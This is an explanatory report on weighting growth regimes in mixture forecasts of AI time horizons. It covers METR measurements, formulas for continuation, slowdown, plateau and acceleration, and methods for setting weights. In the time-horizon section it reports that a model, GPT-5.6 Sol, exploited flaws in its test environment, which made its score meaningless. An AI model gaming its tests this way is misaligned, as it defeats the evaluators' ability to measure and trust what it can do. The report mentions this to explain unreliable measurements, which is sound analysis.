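# Weighting growth scenarios in AI forecasts: mixtures of continuation, slowdown, plateau and acceleration

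## Growth regimes, weights and the mixture forecast

A mixture forecast is a weighted average of several probability distributions, each based on a different assumption about the future. In forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI), these assumptions usually concern growth. Some measures of what AI systems can do have risen exponentially for years, but the record so far does not settle whether the rise will last. Any forecast of when such a measure will reach a certain level depends on the answer. The forecaster can give each possible answer a probability and include them all in the forecast instead of picking one.

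A growth regime is an assumed pattern of future progress, and four regimes cover most of what forecasters have in mind. Under continuation, the measured quantity keeps doubling at its recent pace. Under slowdown, it keeps growing but takes longer to double than before. Under plateau, it approaches a ceiling. Under acceleration, each doubling takes less time than the one before, for instance because AI systems take over part of the research that produces their successors. The forecaster turns each regime into a formula by choosing a doubling time or a ceiling, and gives each regime a probability, called its weight. The weights sum to one.

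### The time horizon

Most of the published examples track a single quantity, the time horizon. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The measure was introduced by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, considers it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

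To measure it, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, put together 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, from one-second multiple-choice questions to projects of about 30 hours. They timed skilled people on most of these tasks. Then they set AI systems to work on the same tasks, scored the attempts automatically, and fitted a curve to each system's results. METR gives the curve as

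p = σ(β(log h − log t)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person the time t. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β governs how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon works out at h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of h if β is 1; Kwa and colleagues found roughly a fifth in practice.

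The horizon measures task difficulty by how long a task takes people with no more context than a new hire or freelancer. A system with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person would. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the group posts new results, defends the exponential fit by arguing that nothing in the data points to a slowdown. It adds that the early part of a levelling curve looks exponential anyway, so tiny changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. This is a fair reason not to fit a plateau, but it doesn't rule one out.

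The measurements are less reliable at the top of the scale. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The estimate also depends on choices that an analyst could reasonably make either way. METR found that leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts it from just under 12 hours to about 7. The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January, 31 of them were eight hours or longer, but only five of those lengths came from timing people on the tasks, and the other 26 were estimates.

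On 8 May 2026, METR reported a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the current suite. Only five tasks in the suite are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the test environment so often that its measured horizon ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how the testers scored the cheating. METR does not endorse any of these values.

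On 20 November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review. In the update, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but work that calls for judgement lags behind. METR staff asked models to design new evaluations and considered none of the results useful. The May figure comes from the older suite and is best treated as a lower bound. The arithmetic below starts from it.

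Even with more long tasks, equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for an AI system. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that no existing measure of AI capability has evenly spaced units, in which case words like "exponential" may describe only the measure. This is manageable when the milestone being forecast is itself a time horizon, but it becomes a problem when the milestone is a real-world outcome.

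### Two ways to go wrong

Mixtures are meant to guard against two errors. The first is status-quo anchoring, which means keeping a forecast too close to the present level or the usual pace of change. The second is naive extrapolation, which means extending a fitted trend without allowing for a change in its rate or shape. Possible examples of both appeared in November 2026.

On 5 November METR reported on the pace of progress at Anthropic, where four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks. They concluded that capabilities there were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI systems' own contribution to the research probably explained most of the difference. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), recalled that METR's own team had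 not foreseen much acceleration and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If his figure and METR's measure the same thing, which they may not, the top of his range only reaches the bottom of METR's. These well-informed people seem to have anchored on the usual pace. It is hard to be sure, though, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported.

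Naam argues the other side in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Forecasters had used general capability scores to extend METR's trend. One such chart, by Benjamin Todd of the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, puts the strongest available systems at tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam compared these kinds of extrapolations with records of real research work. At an 80% success rate, he found task lengths of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upward. The extrapolated horizons were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

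Much of that gap may come from the units. Kwa and colleagues had found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same issues, and METR bases its task lengths on outsiders' times. Naam's stronger point is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extended trend implies. Five months at one company is a short record, though, and progress did continue. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's agents succeeded on 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and 46% in October.

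Naive extrapolation can also underestimate growth. Kwa and colleagues' projection, which they called naive, had AI systems reaching a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. From a horizon of 16 hours in May 2026, growth at the old seven-month doubling time would reach 167 hours in early 2028.

### Mixing distributions and averaging curves

Suppose a forecaster has n regimes in mind. Write Fi(t) for the probability that AI systems reach the milestone by date t if regime i holds. This is the component for that regime, and wi is its weight. The mixture forecast is

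F(t) = w1·F1(t) + ... + wn·Fn(t),

where F(t) is the probability that AI systems reach the milestone by date t, whichever regime turns out to hold. This is ordinary probability theory, and it works only if the regimes exclude one another and leave nothing out. A spurt of growth that ends in a stall, for example, has to go under one of the four headings or get a heading of its own. Nothing forces F(t) to climb to one, either. If a plateau lies below the milestone, its component stays at zero for ever, and the weight on it never turns into an arrival date.

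Averaging the growth curves gives one middle path and one date, which is a different calculation from the mixture forecast and gives a different answer. In an illustrative example, the horizon is 16 hours today, the milestone is 167 hours, and two regimes, continuation and plateau, each have a weight of one half. The horizon doubles every four months under continuation, but under the plateau it rises to 32 hours within the first year and stays there.

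| | Horizon after 24 months | When it reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation | 1,024 hours | month 13.5 |
| Plateau | 32 hours | never |
| Arithmetic mean of the two curves | 528 hours | month 17 |
| Geometric mean of the two curves | 181 hours | month 23 |
| Mixture | 1,024 or 32 hours, with equal chances | 50% by month 13.5, and no higher afterwards |

Under both averaged curves, the milestone is certain to arrive, but in a month when it arrives under neither regime. The two curves' arrival dates differ by half a year because one forecaster averages hours and the other averages heights on a logarithmic chart. The mixture gives a 50% chance of arrival at month 13.5 and a 50% chance that the milestone never arrives, as the forecaster assumed.

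The middle path does little harm if the curves lie close together, say with doubling times of four and five months. It misleads when the regimes diverge widely, which is when the forecast matters most for planning. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, calls a plan bad if it needs more time than a fast outcome in 2027 would leave, and equally bad if it relies on 2027 and has no fallback for a later date. A planner who works from the single date in month 17 can make both mistakes.

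### Three kinds of uncertainty

A forecaster may be unsure which regime holds, how fast growth is within that regime, or what level the milestone requires. Each of these uncertainties enters the formula in a different place.

A mixture forecast represents uncertainty about the regime in its weights and uncertainty about speed within each regime in its components. Uncertainty about speed turns the sudden steps of the example into smooth curves, and it can be large even when everyone agrees on continuation. METR calculated a doubling time of 196 days from the whole record since 2019, 131 days from the models since 2023, and 89 days from those since 2024. Growing from 16 hours to 167 takes about 3.4 doublings, or roughly 22, 14.5 and 10 months at these rates. A forecaster could also read the same three numbers as a sign that the rate itself is rising, which would make them evidence for the acceleration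 regime. Because the two kinds of uncertainty overlap, a forecaster has to take care not to count the same evidence twice.

Speed matters even more within the acceleration regime. In a note on the limits of the measure, a METR researcher points to one parameter in the AI Futures Project's model, which sets how quickly the doublings shorten. According to the note, varying this parameter within the range that the scarce data allow can move the arrival of an automated programmer between 2028 and 2050. But widening the range of speeds is not a substitute for adding regimes. With any constant doubling time, however long, the horizon eventually passes every milestone, so only a plateau allows for the possibility that a milestone is never reached.

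It is also unclear what time horizon a system would need to replace a researcher. With a doubling every four months, the horizon would reach a month of work (167 hours) after 13.5 months and a year of work (about 2,000 hours) after 28. According to the same note, a horizon of several years has no settled meaning, because all the tasks in the suite are self-contained while most jobs of that length involve other people. High scores do not settle whether a system could replace a researcher either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's own capability index.

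With broader milestones, the wording alone can move a forecast by decades, and no choice of growth regime will reconcile forecasters who have different milestones in mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, cites a survey of AI researchers that shows this effect. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

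Unlike uncertainty about speed, uncertainty about the level a milestone requires is common to all the regimes. If the milestone requires 2,000 hours, it does so under both slowdown and acceleration, so the forecaster should use the same range of levels in every component. The same applies to uncertainty about the present level, because the forecast depends on the distance still to cover. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 5 to 66 hours, spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at four months per doubling.

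All this suggests that the forecaster should first define the milestone and write each regime as a curve with a range of speeds. The next step is to set the weights using past data, what is known about causes, and surveys. The forecaster then combines the components with the formula and tests the result by changing one choice at a time (a weight, a doubling time or the level of the milestone) and recording how much the forecast changes.

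## Writing each growth regime as a curve

All the regimes can start from the same two numbers, the present horizon and its doubling time. They differ in what happens to the doubling time afterwards. The examples here use the settings that *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) chose for the AI 2027 model, which are an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. AI systems passed 15 minutes long ago, so these numbers are useful for comparing the shapes of the curves but not for forecasting.

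In the formulas, t is the number of months since the start, H is the horizon at that time, H0 is the horizon at the start, and T is the doubling time at the start.

### Continuation and slowdown

Under continuation the doubling time never changes, so

H = H0·2^(t/T).

The exponent t/T counts the doublings. With a doubling time T of 4.5 months, the horizon doubles ten times in 45 months, growing from 15 minutes to 256 hours. The horizon grows from its starting value H0 to a milestone M in n = log2(M/H0) doublings, which take nT months.

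Slowdown can mean two quite different things. In the gradual version, each doubling takes a fixed fraction b longer than the one before. Lifland and Jurkovic set b at 0.1, so the doublings take 4.5 months, 4.95, 5.4 and so on. The time for n doublings is T·((1+b)^n − 1)/b, and the curve is

H = H0·(1 + bt/T)^q, with q = ln 2/ln(1+b).

For b = 0.1, the horizon grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, with the power q about 7.3. It eventually passes every milestone, but distant ones can take a very long time to reach.

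In the other version, the doubling time jumps once, at some date s, from T to a longer constant value T′:

H = H0·2^(s/T + (t−s)/T′) for t later than s.

A break like this makes sense if an input to AI progress stops growing as fast as it did. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work this out for computing power, or compute. In their model the horizon depends on effective compute, which is the compute used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, and experiments also use compute. If compute grows at a steady rate, the efficiency of the algorithms soon grows at a fixed multiple of that rate. Everything then traces back to one input:

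growth rate of H = c × growth rate of research compute,

where c is a constant that the forecaster estimates from past data. If compute growth halves, the growth rate of the horizon halves too, and the doubling time doubles.

This only works if the horizon is a power-law function of effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues checked that with the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, whose members share algorithms but differ in training compute. Once each combination of model family and benchmark had its own baseline, a single slope on logarithmic scales explained about 91% of the remaining variation. The relationship levelled off somewhat at the top, and Whitfill and colleagues do not regard the test as decisive.

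They then used OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% success then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success it arrives seven years later than the trend implies. More distant milestones are delayed more, because the delay from a break at date s equals the number of doublings remaining at that date multiplied by T′ − T. If the doubling time in the running example rises from 4.5 to 9 months in month 24, a 167-hour milestone arrives 18 months later and a 2,000-hour milestone arrives 34 months later.

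### Plateau

The usual formula for a plateau is the logistic curve. Written with the same symbols as the others, it is

H = C/(1 + (C/H0 − 1)·2^(−t/T)),

where C is the ceiling. As long as H is far below C, the horizon doubles roughly every T months, as under continuation. Growth in hours per month peaks when H reaches half of C, a point called the inflection. By then the proportional growth rate has already fallen to half its early value, and there is less than one doubling left. Anyone who waits for the inflection before believing in a plateau will get very little warning.

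Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, propose this curve as an alternative to METR's exponential. They also model AI capability as the product of several technologies, each with its own logistic curve. They use two, the base language model and the later training that teaches it to reason step by step. They prove that if the inflection points are evenly spaced, the product grows exponentially before the first one and levels off after the last. In between, each technology that flattens lowers the growth rate. With three equal technologies, the rate falls from three units to two, then one, then zero. Ge and colleagues describe the middle stretch as continued exponential growth with a shrinking base. In this report's terms, it is a slowdown that ends in a plateau, unless people keep inventing new technologies to add to the product.

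The forecaster also has to decide what C is a ceiling on. Some scores have a ceiling because of how the test works. Lifland and Jurkovic's second forecasting method begins with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with a numerical score, and they assume that scores follow a logistic curve. The data could not tell them the ceiling, so they drew it from a bell curve centred on 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and asked when AI systems would score 1.5. Moving the ceiling by 0.25 shifted the date by about half a year. A ceiling below 1.5 would have meant that the date never came. But a system that has reached the top of RE-Bench can go on improving at things RE-Bench doesn't test, and Lifland and Jurkovic list several that a superhuman coder would still need, such as handling large codebases and working without ready-made feedback. (A superhuman coder, in their definition, can do any coding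 task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply.)

The time horizon has no such built-in maximum, as Ge and colleagues point out, but progress can still look flat or be unreadable if the test suite has few long tasks. Pooling many benchmarks also gets around the problem, because the harder ones still measure progress after models reach the top scores on the easier ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index pools benchmarks this way, but Fithian notes that doing so makes its units harder to interpret.

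The claim that the ability itself has a ceiling is much stronger and needs a proposed cause, such as a shortage of training data or a limit to what current methods can learn. A flattening benchmark is weak evidence for it unless harder measures flatten too.

### Acceleration and the date of infinity

In the AI 2027 model's version of acceleration, each doubling takes a fraction a less time than the last. The first takes T months, the next T(1−a), the one after that T(1−a)², and so on. Let S be the time for n doublings:

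S = T + T(1−a) + T(1−a)² + ... + T(1−a)^(n−1).

Multiplying both sides by (1−a) moves every term along by one place. Subtracting the result from S then cancels everything except the first term and one term left over at the end:

aS = T − T(1−a)^n, so S = T·(1 − (1−a)^n)/a.

As n increases, (1−a)^n shrinks towards zero and S approaches T/a. This means that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. With T = 4.5 months and a = 0.1, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, in December 2028. The same result comes from following the length of the next doubling, which after t months is T − at. Every month that passes takes a tenth of a month off it, and after 45 months there is nothing left. The curve is

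H = H0·(1 − at/T)^(−r), with r = ln 2/(−ln(1−a)),

and r is about 6.6 when a is 0.1.

The date T/a does not depend on H0, so starting at 15 nanoseconds gives the same December 2028 date as starting at 15 minutes. The pseudonymous critic titotal objected to this. The modellers' reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, accepts the arithmetic but argues against changing the starting horizon alone. If doublings get easier as systems become more capable, a less capable system must also have a longer doubling time, which shifts the curve to the right. Starting ten doublings lower, for example, would mean a first doubling of 12.9 months and an infinity date 129 months away. This answer is reasonable, and it also applies to updating the model, because a forecaster who enters a newly measured horizon but keeps the old doubling time restarts the acceleration.

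The infinity date is very sensitive to both of its parameters. Lifland and Jurkovic's 80% interval for the doubling time, 2.5 to 9 months, puts the date 25 to 90 months away. Halving a to 0.05 doubles the time until then.

Whether an infinite time horizon makes sense depends on how the horizon is defined. METR measures tasks by how long they take people, so a system that could do everything people can do, at the required success rate, would have no longest task, and therefore an infinite horizon despite its finite ability. Lifland and Jurkovic themselves raised a difficulty in 2025. The tests grade systems on their absolute success rate, and if that rate keeps falling as tasks get longer, it eventually drops below 80% and the horizon stays finite. The later reply argues that the rate could level off above 80%. If so, a system's ability could approach a limit while its time horizon rose sharply,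 and the same future would count as a plateau in ability and an acceleration in time horizon.

Acceleration does not have to involve infinity, however. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* argues that people manage long projects with general skills such as planning and dividing up work, so that going from a horizon of one second to one day should take more new skills than going from one year to 100,000 years. This is an argument for shrinking doubling times, but it doesn't pick out a formula. A quadratic in the logarithm of the horizon also has shrinking doubling times:

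H = H0·2^(t/T + ct²).

Here c sets how quickly growth speeds up. The doubling time keeps falling but never reaches zero, and H is finite at every date. The quadratic in the table below has c = 0.00234 and T = 4.74 months. At month 0, these values give it the same growth rate and acceleration as the curve on which each doubling is 10% shorter than the last.

| Horizon in hours | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 | Month 45 |
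|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | 1.6 | 10 | 64 | 256 |
| Slowdown: each doubling 10% longer | 1.4 | 5.6 | 18 | 39 |
| Slowdown: doubling time 9 months from month 24 | 1.6 | 10 | 25 | 51 |
| Plateau at 40 hours | 1.5 | 8.1 | 25 | 35 |
| Acceleration: each doubling 10% shorter | 1.9 | 38 | 9,900 | infinite |
| Acceleration: quadratic | 1.8 | 21 | 396 | 4,800 |

The two acceleration curves differ by about 5% after a year, far less than the error in any measured horizon, but by a factor of 25 after three years. Readers therefore learn little from a 40% weight on acceleration unless the forecaster also gives the formula.

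The exact milestone matters less if growth accelerates and more if it slows. Jurkovic's median estimate of the horizon that a superhuman coder needs was 1.5 working months, and Lifland's was ten working years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the two levels arrive only 8 months apart. The gap is 29 months under continuation and 97 months if each doubling takes 10% longer.

### When a regime begins

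So far the accelerating and gradually slowing curves have changed pace from month 0, while the break came at month 24. The starting date is a separate modelling choice, and it can change the answer as much as the rate can. If the horizon doubles m times at the ordinary pace before it starts to accelerate, the infinity date moves from T/a to mT + T/a. For example, if acceleration starts at a horizon of 8 hours, five doublings above 15 minutes, the infinity date moves from month 45 to month 67.5.

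In the April 2025 version of the AI 2027 model, each simulation accelerated either from the first month or not at all. In May, Lifland changed the model so that acceleration begins at a random point, with a probability that rises with the time horizon. Only a quarter of the simulations then accelerated from the start. The change made the median arrival of a superhuman coder five months later in the method that extends the time horizon, and one month earlier in the RE-Bench method, which begins from a higher horizon.

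A random onset fits the argument for acceleration better. If long tasks get easier because of general planning skills, those skills should matter little for 15-minute tasks and a lot for tasks that take several months. Lifland writes in the reply to titotal that he expects substantial acceleration to start somewhere between horizons of weeks and months, and that his formula therefore speeds up too much at short horizons. However, a random onset adds another parameter for which there is hardly any data.

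It also matters whether a change in growth is triggered by a date or by a level of capability. Lifland and Jurkovic's RE-Bench method halves the growth of compute from 2029, whatever AI systems can do by then, but their random acceleration depends on the horizon. If progress is faster than expected, the acceleration comes sooner but the slowdown still starts in 2029, when more of the doublings are already complete.

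### Feedback from AI research

If AI systems speed up AI research, even a component labelled "exponential" will grow faster than exponentially in calendar time. The AI 2027 model includes this feedback. It measures progress in months at the 2024 pace, and as AI systems take over more research, each calendar month produces more than one month of such progress. The 45% or 50% that Lifland and Jurkovic gave to exponential growth therefore applies to the trend before this feedback, as they clarified in a note added in December 2025.

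In Lifland's settings, AI help makes algorithmic progress about 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast by the time a superhuman coder arrives. The intended multiplier halfway is 1.87. Algorithms account for half of all progress, and compute, which AI help does not speed up, accounts for the other half. Overall progress is therefore about 1.4 times the 2024 pace at the halfway point and 4.75 times at the end. A doubling that takes 4.5 months at the 2024 pace takes about 3.1 months at the halfway point and less than one month at the end. The simulation applies the same feedback to the superexponential and subexponential components.

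In a simplified model of how the two effects combine, each doubling requires d times as much progress as the last and multiplies the pace of research by g. Each doubling then takes d/g times as long as the one before. If d is 1, which is pure continuation before feedback, and g is 1.05, each doubling takes nearly 5% less time than the last, and the horizon becomes infinite after about 94 months. If d and g are both 1.1, the trend is subexponential before feedback, but with feedback the doubling time stays constant, which is continuation.

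The later *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model* (2025) handles these influences separately. Slower growth in compute and labour bends the curve down, automated research bends it up, and a difficulty factor like d sets how much effective compute each further doubling takes. This makes it easier to see which assumption most affects the forecast, but the assumptions must still be compatible. Whitfill and colleagues, for example, assume that compute alone limits algorithmic progress, which rules out a runaway loop driven by automated researchers. A forecaster who adopts their slowdown and also adds strong research feedback is therefore contradicting the assumption behind that slowdown.

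### A checklist for a set of regimes

Before putting weights on a set of regimes, or trusting somebody else's, it is worth checking four things.

- The regimes should exclude one another. A plateau at 10,000 hours, doublings that lengthen by 1% each, and an acceleration that begins after the milestone all look like continuation up to 167 hours. Numerical boundaries prevent this. A forecaster could, for instance, count as continuation any path whose doubling time at the end of 2028, feedback included, lies between 3.5 and 6 months.

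- Together they should cover everything that could happen. Lifland and Jurkovic's set has no plateau, since their subexponential curve passes every milestone eventually. They also assume away catastrophes, major supply disruptions, and slowdowns imposed by governments or by the companies themselves. That is legitimate, but it makes the result a conditional forecast, and anyone who wants an unconditional one has to add weight for the missing cases.

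- An outsider should be able to tell by a stated date which regime held. In month 45 of the example, the plateau and the two slowdowns give 35, 39 and 51 hours. All three would fit inside METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, so no test on that date could separate them. By month 90 they give 40, about 740 and about 1,600 hours, and the difference is obvious. The forecaster should name the task suite and success rate in advance, along with a date late enough for the curves to have parted.

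- Every curve should stay finite over the forecast period. An infinite horizon does no harm when the question is when AI systems reach a particular milestone, because the curve passes each finite level on a definite date. It does harm when the question is how long the horizon will be on a particular date. Even a 1% weight on a curve that has already reached infinity makes the average of the whole mixture infinite, so the forecaster must report medians and other percentiles or use a curve that stays finite, such as the quadratic.

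## What past data say about which regime holds

Comparing how well each regime's curve fits past measurements of time horizons gives little basis for weighting the regimes, because the curves lie close together over the years that METR has measured and diverge mostly afterwards. The comparison can still rule out some particular curves.

### Several curves, one past

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, tested this with item-response theory, a method from educational testing. Raw exam marks depend on which questions the students happened to get, so an item-response model estimates an ability for every student and a difficulty for every question at the same time. With AI systems as the students and METR's tasks as the questions, the chance of success is

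p = σ(a(θ − d)),

where θ is the system's ability, d is the task's difficulty, and σ is the S-shaped function from METR's own formula. The factor a, called discrimination, sets how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones.

METR's formula treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. In Moss's version, a task's difficulty is the sum of a term that rises with the logarithm of the time the task takes people and a random amount for each task. The random amount varies so much that a task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is as hard as an ordinary task 4.7 times as long.

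The growth regimes differ in how ability, θ, changes over time. If ability rises in a straight line, the horizon grows exponentially, which is continuation. Moss compared the straight line with a quadratic, a power law (which can bend upwards or downwards) and an S-curve with a ceiling, using results up to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. All four fitted about equally well but gave very different dates for a horizon of 125 years, which Moss took as the level the AI Futures Project requires for an automated coder.

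| Ability over time | 125-year horizon at 50% success: mean (95% interval) | The same at 80% success on a random task |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) | August 2034 (April 2033 to February 2036) |
| Quadratic | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) | December 2030 (February 2029 to December 2033) |
| Power law | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) | September 2031 (September 2029 to March 2035) |
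| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

Moss points out that even these intervals are too narrow, because the model treats the human task times as exact. Moss also did not check how much the results depend on the priors, the assumptions made before seeing the data.

The fitted power law bent upwards, so it did not support a gradual slowdown. But the S-curve, which eventually stops rising completely, fitted just as well. An S-curve can follow a straight line up to the last measurement and flatten afterwards, whereas a power law has to bend along its whole length. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, as the AI 2027 model's does. Fitting it left the estimate of that date practically unchanged from the prior, so the data were uninformative about the date.

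As an illustration, Moss put half the weight on the quadratic and half on the power law. The mean date for a 125-year horizon at 80% success is then April 2031, midway between the two curves' means. Averaging the means works here only because the S-curve got no weight. If a curve that never reaches the milestone got even 5%, the mixture would have no mean date, though it would still have a median.

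The 80% figures drew most of the criticism. Moss claimed that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because METR considers only tasks of typical difficulty for their length. Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the group's method comes closer to averaging over all tasks, and Moss withdrew that part of the argument. Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspects that Moss's spread of difficulties includes errors in the task lengths that researchers had only estimated. The dispute matters less for the choice of regime, because in Moss's model the stricter definition delays each curve by about one or two years without changing their order.

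Kwa also objected that Moss had used only METR's newer data set, although METR has results back to GPT-2 in 2019. Kwa expected the straight line and a slightly bent power law to fit the whole period best, and the other shapes to fit it badly. Moss then refitted all four shapes to the combined data, and their predictive scores were even closer together than before. However, the older systems put a visible kink in the trend that no single smooth curve fits well.

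titotal, the critic of the AI 2027 model, had made a similar point in 2025 with two curves that both accelerate. In one, doublings start at 4.6 months and each takes 8.4% less time than the last. In the other, the logarithm of the horizon is a quadratic in time. Each has three adjustable numbers, METR's record then had 11 data points, and the difference in fit is negligible. By 2030 the first curve gives an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months. So the data cannot settle the formula even for a forecaster who is certain of acceleration.

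### Turning predictive scores into weights

Moss compared the four shapes by leave-one-out prediction. For each result, the model is fitted to all the others and then used to calculate the probability of the one left out. The score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. The best and worst shapes differed by about 6 points, and by about 3 in the refit.

One way to set the weights is to make them proportional to e raised to the score. A gap of 6 points would then mean odds of about 400 to 1, which is implausibly high for curves that look the same on a chart. The odds are this high partly because the formula treats every result as independent evidence. METR usually lets each system attempt a task several times, and Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of these sets of attempts were all successes or all failures. If the attempts were independent, the figure would be about 60%.

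Stacking takes a different approach and looks for the mixture that would have predicted best. It chooses the weights that maximise

log(w1·p11 + ... + wn·pn1) + ... + log(w1·p1m + ... + wn·pnm),

where pij is the probability that curve i gave to held-out result j, and m is the number of results. A curve earns weight by predicting results that the others miss. Two curves with identical predictions can share their weight in any proportion, because the sum stays the same.

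Stacking weights can also mislead when two curves fit almost equally well. Suppose curve A gave a probability of 0.5 to six of ten results and 0.3 to the other four, and curve B did the reverse. Stacking gives A a weight of 90%. If A had done better on five results instead of six, its weight would be 50%. One result moves the weight by 40 percentage points, although the 90% mixture scores only 0.2 points higher than an even split. One reader of Moss's post fitted a line with a bend to METR's data. The fit put the bend in early 2024, with a slope more than seven times as steep afterwards, and the bent line got 64% of the stacking weight against a straight one. The reader noted that the two fitted almost equally well and called the result a lean. Using 64% as the weight in a forecast mixture would overstate the evidence for the bend.

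Leave-one-out scores are also a poor test of the trend's shape. The held-out item is usually one system's result on one task, and the model can estimate that system's ability from its results on all the other tasks, so the shape of the trend hardly affects the prediction. A better test would hold out the newest systems and predict their results from those of older ones. That would give only a handful of test cases a year, and each would cover only a short time ahead.

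Even a perfect score on that test could leave the long-run weights unchanged, because past results can shift weight between regimes only if the regimes give those results different probabilities. Suppose one regime has the present trend continuing forever and another has it breaking in 2028, when computing power grows more slowly. Both give every past result the same probability, so their relative weights have to come from something other than past results. The same is true of a regime in which growth accelerates only once horizons reach several weeks.

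### A sigmoid forecast and how it fared

Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that METR's data fit a plateau as well as they fit exponential growth. METR had reported that a logistic curve fitted to its data reaches its inflection point only in the distant future. Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the 15 frontier models in METR's data, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025.

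The two results differ largely because the groups measured error differently. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts the same for a weak system as for a strong one. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, so an error of ten minutes counts the same for a system with a horizon of two seconds as for one with a horizon of two hours. The few strongest systems therefore practically determine the curve. Over the short final stretch those systems cover, a steady gain in minutes looks like the middle of a sigmoid.

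In their two-technology model, the horizon is

h = γ1·b·(1 + γ2·r),

where b is the capability of the base language model and r is the contribution of reasoning, which is zero for systems without it. The constants γ1 and γ2 set the size of each part. When both b and r are sigmoids, the base model's inflection falls on 21 November 2024 and that of reasoning on 6 June 2026. The idea is that base models were already levelling off when training for step-by-step reasoning, starting with OpenAI's o1, took over the growth. Ge and colleagues leave it to people with knowledge of the field to judge how likely another advance as large as reasoning is.

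The mean squared errors Ge and colleagues report differ widely but are weak evidence about the shape of the trend: 27 for the single sigmoid, 204 for the two-technology model with sigmoids, 340 for METR's exponential, and 2,875 for the two-technology model with exponentials. Ge and colleagues list serious limits on the comparison. They scored every curve on the data used to fit it, their models have more parameters than METR's, and the two groups optimised different things. The two-technology model with exponentials also has a reasoning term close to zero, which makes it practically the same curve as METR's, yet its error is eight times as large. The fitting method must account for that gap. Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible and offer the plateau as an alternative that deserves consideration.

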